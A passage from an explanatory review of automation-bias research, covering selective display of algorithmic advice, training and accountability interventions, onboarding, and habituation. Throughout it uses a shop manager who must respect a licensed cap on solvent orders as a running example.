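A tool could show its recommendation only when doing so is likely to improve the person's decision. Noti and Chen trained a second model to decide when to show the algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk. They trained it on 6,250 earlier predictions, each labelled by whether the algorithm or the person had been more accurate. In a new experiment, 1,096 people made 50 predictions each. They gave their own estimate first, then saw the algorithm's in every case, only in selected cases, or not at all.

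| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average error in percentage points | Violators wrongly rated as low risk | Non-violators wrongly rated as high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.0 | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Every time | 42.2 | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| When the model judged it useful | 37.8 | 51.4% | 22.9% |

Selective advice gave the lowest average error of the three methods, even though the model showed the algorithm's estimate in only 37% of cases. But it missed more violations while raising fewer false alarms, and this lowered the average error because most defendants in the data did not break their release terms. The increase in missed violations would be a bad sign for a shop that cares mainly about staying within its licence.

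People also gave the advice more weight when they saw it less often. On a measure of how far the algorithm's estimate moved people's predictions, the result was 0.32 for those who saw it every time, 0.81 for those who saw it only in cases the model selected, and 0.77 for those who saw it in randomly chosen cases. Careful selection therefore explains little of the increase. People seem to take a recommendation more seriously when they see fewer of them, which is dangerous if the recommendation ignores a binding rule, though useful if it is right.

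The training method creates a further problem for unlisted rules. Suppose the shop trains a similar model on profit, using records that do not mention the licence. Whenever a manager obeys the cap and orders 60, ordering 100 would look more profitable in those records. The model would learn to show the recommendation in the cases where the manager had remembered the rule.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, analyse selective advice mathematically. They allow the human to have information that the algorithm lacks, and they let the algorithm recommend one action, recommend the other, or stay silent. If D is the human's final decision, R the recommended one and Y the resulting benefit, the expected benefit has two parts:

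E[Y(D)] = E[Y(R)] + E[Y(D) − Y(R)].

The first part is the benefit of carrying out every recommendation automatically, and the second is what the human adds or loses by departing from the recommendations. A designer who improves only the first part may worsen the combined result if people follow the algorithm when they would have done better alone.

McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different algorithms. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow it only when uncertain. They outperformed both people without help and any of the algorithms alone. This supports designing recommendations around what people already do well, but hiring performance is a goal to maximise rather than a rule people must follow.

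They compare what the same person would do with and without a recommendation, and that approach is helpful for the solvent order. Managers could respond in four ways.

| Manager | Order with no recommendation | Order when the tool recommends 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies the cap | 60 | 60 |
| Applies the cap unless the tool recommends more | 60 | 100 |
| Never thinks of the cap | Over 60 | 100 |
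| Thinks of the cap only because 100 looks too large | Over 60 | 60 |

Withholding the recommendation prevents a breach only by managers who would otherwise abandon the cap after seeing it. It makes no difference to managers who never think of the cap, and it harms those who would have remembered the cap on seeing such a large number. McLaughlin and Spiess rule out this last group by assuming that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended action. That may be reasonable in hiring, but an absurdly large recommended order could well make a manager stop and think.

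The prescribing experiment gives a rough idea of the balance. The rise in missed errors means the failing aid must have turned at least 29 correct decisions in 100 into misses, and more if it also helped some students notice a problem. A plain recommendation might have a smaller effect because it wouldn't include that aid's false alarms.

A shop could withhold recommendations without a trained model by switching them off for every product that needs a licence. This requires a list of restricted products but not the details of each rule. Managers would spend more time on those orders, and some would forecast demand less accurately than the tool.

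## Training and instructing reviewers

The shop could also leave the tool as it is and train the manager. It could teach her the rules, explain automation bias, let her practise with a tool that makes mistakes, or teach her where this tool tends to fail. Each kind of training would affect the errors described earlier differently. The table shows what each might do for the solvent order, though most of its entries are untested predictions.

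| Training | Rule missed | Rule wrongly combined with the advice | Rule outweighed by profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the rules | Helps if she never learned the cap | Helps if she learns to treat the cap as a maximum | May help if she learns that no profit justifies exceeding it |
| Explaining automation bias | May prompt her to look beyond the output | Little effect | Little effect |
| Practice with a failing tool | Helps if the tool fails by staying silent | Helps only if feedback shows that 80 units is also too many | Little effect |
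| Teaching where the tool fails | Helps if the lesson covers licensed goods | Tells her to distrust the 100, but not what to order | Little effect |

A manager who has never seen the licence needs to be taught its rules. The solvent manager has read hers, so she may gain more from being taught how to apply it. The forecasting experiments provide some evidence for this kind of instruction, since encouraging people to adjust the algorithm's figure only for their private information reduced their errors. Most training experiments, however, are about problems that people miss altogether.

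### Explaining automation bias

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. This appears to be the experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*. An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

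During training, some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they must. A third group learned that they must check, and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

Explaining the errors to students reduced commission errors by about a third. Students given the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could check. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a clear improvement.

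Nothing clearly reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever their training and whether or not they saw the word "Verify". That word appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so it could not remind students to check the gauges when the aid gave none. An order to check every instruction doesn't cover those moments either. Students who were taught about omission errors were also taught to watch the gauges when the aid gave no instruction, but they did no better.

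The events were easy to spot without an aid. In another experiment in the same report, students without one missed an average of 0.18 of six such events, while students with one missed 2.44. Training therefore had plenty of room to help. Skitka doesn't report omissions separately for each kind of training, so a small benefit is still possible. The result suggests that a talk on automation bias might make the shop manager more sceptical of the tool's demand forecast without making her think of the licence.

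### Adding a second reviewer

Pairs in the same experiment missed as many unannounced events as students working alone, who missed about 31%. If two people watched independently and all events were equally hard, they would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31).

However, the co-pilot monitored only part of the time, because they also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot pressed the buttons. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots in a parallel simulation, but they all worked in pairs, so we can't tell from it whether a second pilot helped.

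A second signature on the solvent order may add little if both managers read the same three figures. The shop could instead give the second manager only the licence, the current stock and the size of the order. Neither experiment tested dividing the work like this.

### Practice with an aid that fails

People seem to learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being told that it might, but what they learn depends on how it fails. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them which faults they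 had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults before it missed one. It later missed another, and finally it gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
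| Students who overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The percentages for the first missed fault imply 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. These groups are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The training did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis.

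In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but in an exploratory analysis they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent.

Many obvious training examples, such as an invented legal case or a wrong price, show the tool stating something false. They may teach people to check what is on the page rather than look for unlisted rules. To prepare the manager for the solvent order, the shop would need to train her with reports that look normal but leave out a rule that the order breaks.

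After the aid missed a fault in the test, the students who had only heard the warning did almost as well as the others. They probably noticed their mistake because the life-support system soon went out of range. An unlawful order gives no such signal, and the manager may not hear about it until an inspector visits.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested how seeing an aid make a wrong diagnosis affected 88 students using a similar simulation. Half of them saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it made another at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. This is good evidence that one bad experience can reduce commission errors, but the aid never failed to announce a fault, so the study provides little evidence about omission errors.

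### Why "double-check" may not be enough

The 80% in the spacecraft experiment also shows how weak an instruction can be, because all of those students had been warned to cross-check. The medical students in the prescribing experiment received a similar instruction and still missed most of the unsafe medicines when the aid failed.

A manager told to "please double-check this order" can comply by rechecking the price, demand and shelf life without looking at the licence. A general notice that the recommendation may be incomplete has the same weakness. The instruction "Compare the order and current stock with the licence" would tell her what to check and where to look.

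Even a complete check can fail, often through the "looking but not seeing" mentioned earlier. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. When the researchers asked what that information had shown, four could not report it correctly. The fifth could, but followed the diagnosis anyway. Asking the manager to write down the cap might help her take it in.

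A general warning can still make people check more. *Check the box!* (2023) tested one in hiring, with 93 participants, mostly psychology students. They had a printed list of requirements for each of two jobs and used a dashboard to choose five applicants out of ten. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement. This is close to the solvent case, since the participants had the rule on their desks and the recommendation did not account for it.

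One group of participants read a warning that similar systems make errors, so they should check all the relevant information. They checked more than people who had read only a description of the dashboard. Across the experiment, people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though the more careful participants may have done well without any warning. The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly. A manager who rechecked the wrong figures and felt surer as a result would be worse off.

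### Accountability

Reminding the manager that she is already responsible for the order might not make her check more. In the hiring experiment, another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. They reported feeling more responsible than the other groups, but they did not check more than people who had read only the basic description.

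Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) held professional pilots to different levels of accountability in a flight simulation and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors. But this pattern emerged only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their work.

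By contrast, *Check the box!* cites a flight simulation study, published by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, in which holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. People made more errors with the less reliable aid, but accountability removed the difference. That experiment tested responses to wrong information from the aid rather than missing information.

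What the manager is accountable for probably also matters. If her employer judges her on sales, reminding her that she is responsible for the order could make her more eager to buy 100 units.

Asking a manager afterwards how she made a decision is an unreliable way to find out whether she checked the licence. Mosier and colleagues reported that the pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A manager who usually opens the licence could sincerely report that she had opened it this time, even if she hadn't.

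### Teaching where a particular tool fails

*Onboarding* is training that people receive before they start using a system. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used it to teach people when to rely on an AI and when to ignore it. Their software looks for groups of similar cases in which people's usual reliance on the AI leads to mistakes. The value of teaching people about a group of cases N is

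G(N) = Σ (error with usual reliance − error if people follow the lesson),

added up over the cases in N. A language model then describes each group in words, and people study the descriptions with examples before they begin work.

Onboarding improved accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy images. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions, and showing people advice on when to rely on the AI, without onboarding, made their answers worse. The evidence on written descriptions of a model's weak spots is about as mixed.

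When the lessons are written automatically, people don't have to work out for themselves where the AI fails. In an earlier study by the same group, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people worked through examples and drew their own conclusions about where a simulated AI failed. Only half of them described its weak areas accurately, as Mozannar and colleagues later reported, and those people performed significantly better than the rest.

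This method has weaknesses when a rule is unlisted. The software learns from past cases with known right answers, so it would learn the wrong answers from records that judge orders only by profit, as would a model that selects when to show recommendations. The software also ignores groups below a minimum size. If the minimum is 5% of cases, a shop with 20 solvent orders among its last 1,000 would get no lesson about them, however serious the breaches.

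The lessons also offer only two choices, using the AI's answer or ignoring it. The manager should do neither with the solvent order, because she needs the tool's forecast to know that demand exceeds 60 and the licence to know how much she may order. Mozannar and colleagues leave lessons on combining human and AI judgement to future work.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* warns that somebody could fabricate the AI's answers during training to make workers rely on it. A supplier could mislead the manager without fabricating anything by choosing only orders that happened to comply with every rule.

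### Training people to recall a missing rule

None of these experiments trained people specifically to recall rules that an output leaves out, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The training in the spacecraft experiment comes closest, because students practised with an aid that stayed silent, but they knew which gauges to look at and could call up each one with a click. The hiring experiment involved something closer to an omitted rule, but participants had the requirements on paper and got a warning instead of practice.

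A course for the manager could combine the two. She would review a series of purchasing reports, decide on each order, and then learn which rule, if any, she had missed. Some orders would have to comply with every rule, or she might learn to reject everything. The missing rules would also have to vary. The spacecraft students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen, so if the reports only ever leave out the licence, she may learn to check the licence and still forget the insurance policy. Testing her on a rule that never came up in training would show whether she had learned to look for missing rules in general.

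### How long training lasts and who benefits

The spacecraft students took a 100-minute test on the same day as their training. In the later experiment, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust in the aid after a wrong one, but their extra checking lasted for the whole two-hour session. Students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the information they needed to check each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. It is encouraging that their checking did not fade as their trust returned, but two hours is short compared with a year of weekly orders.

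Few trials examine how people change with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They split the total effect of a tool at a given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The immediate effect is the change when someone first uses the tool, and the habituation effect is the further change from continued use. Suppose the purchasing tool raises the share of unlawful orders by 5 percentage points on first use and by 20 points after six months. Habituation accounts for 15 of those 20 points, and a training course that the shop tests only on the first day could remove the initial 5 points but leave the other 15. Wang and Baiocchi also define a *skilling effect*, which compares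 people who lose a tool after using it with people who never had it. Measuring this effect would show whether managers who have relied on the tool for months still think of the cap without it.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The fall from 80% to 18.2% in the spacecraft experiment shows that training can have some effect, but 18.2% is still a high rate for breaking a binding rule. In the accountability experiment, professional pilots with more experience were more prone to omission errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

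These findings show who makes the errors, but they don't show who gains from training. The main training experiments used students, and none compared the students' progress with experts'. A new manager might benefit most from learning the cap, while one who has worked under it for ten years already knows it and might gain more from practice with reports that leave it out.
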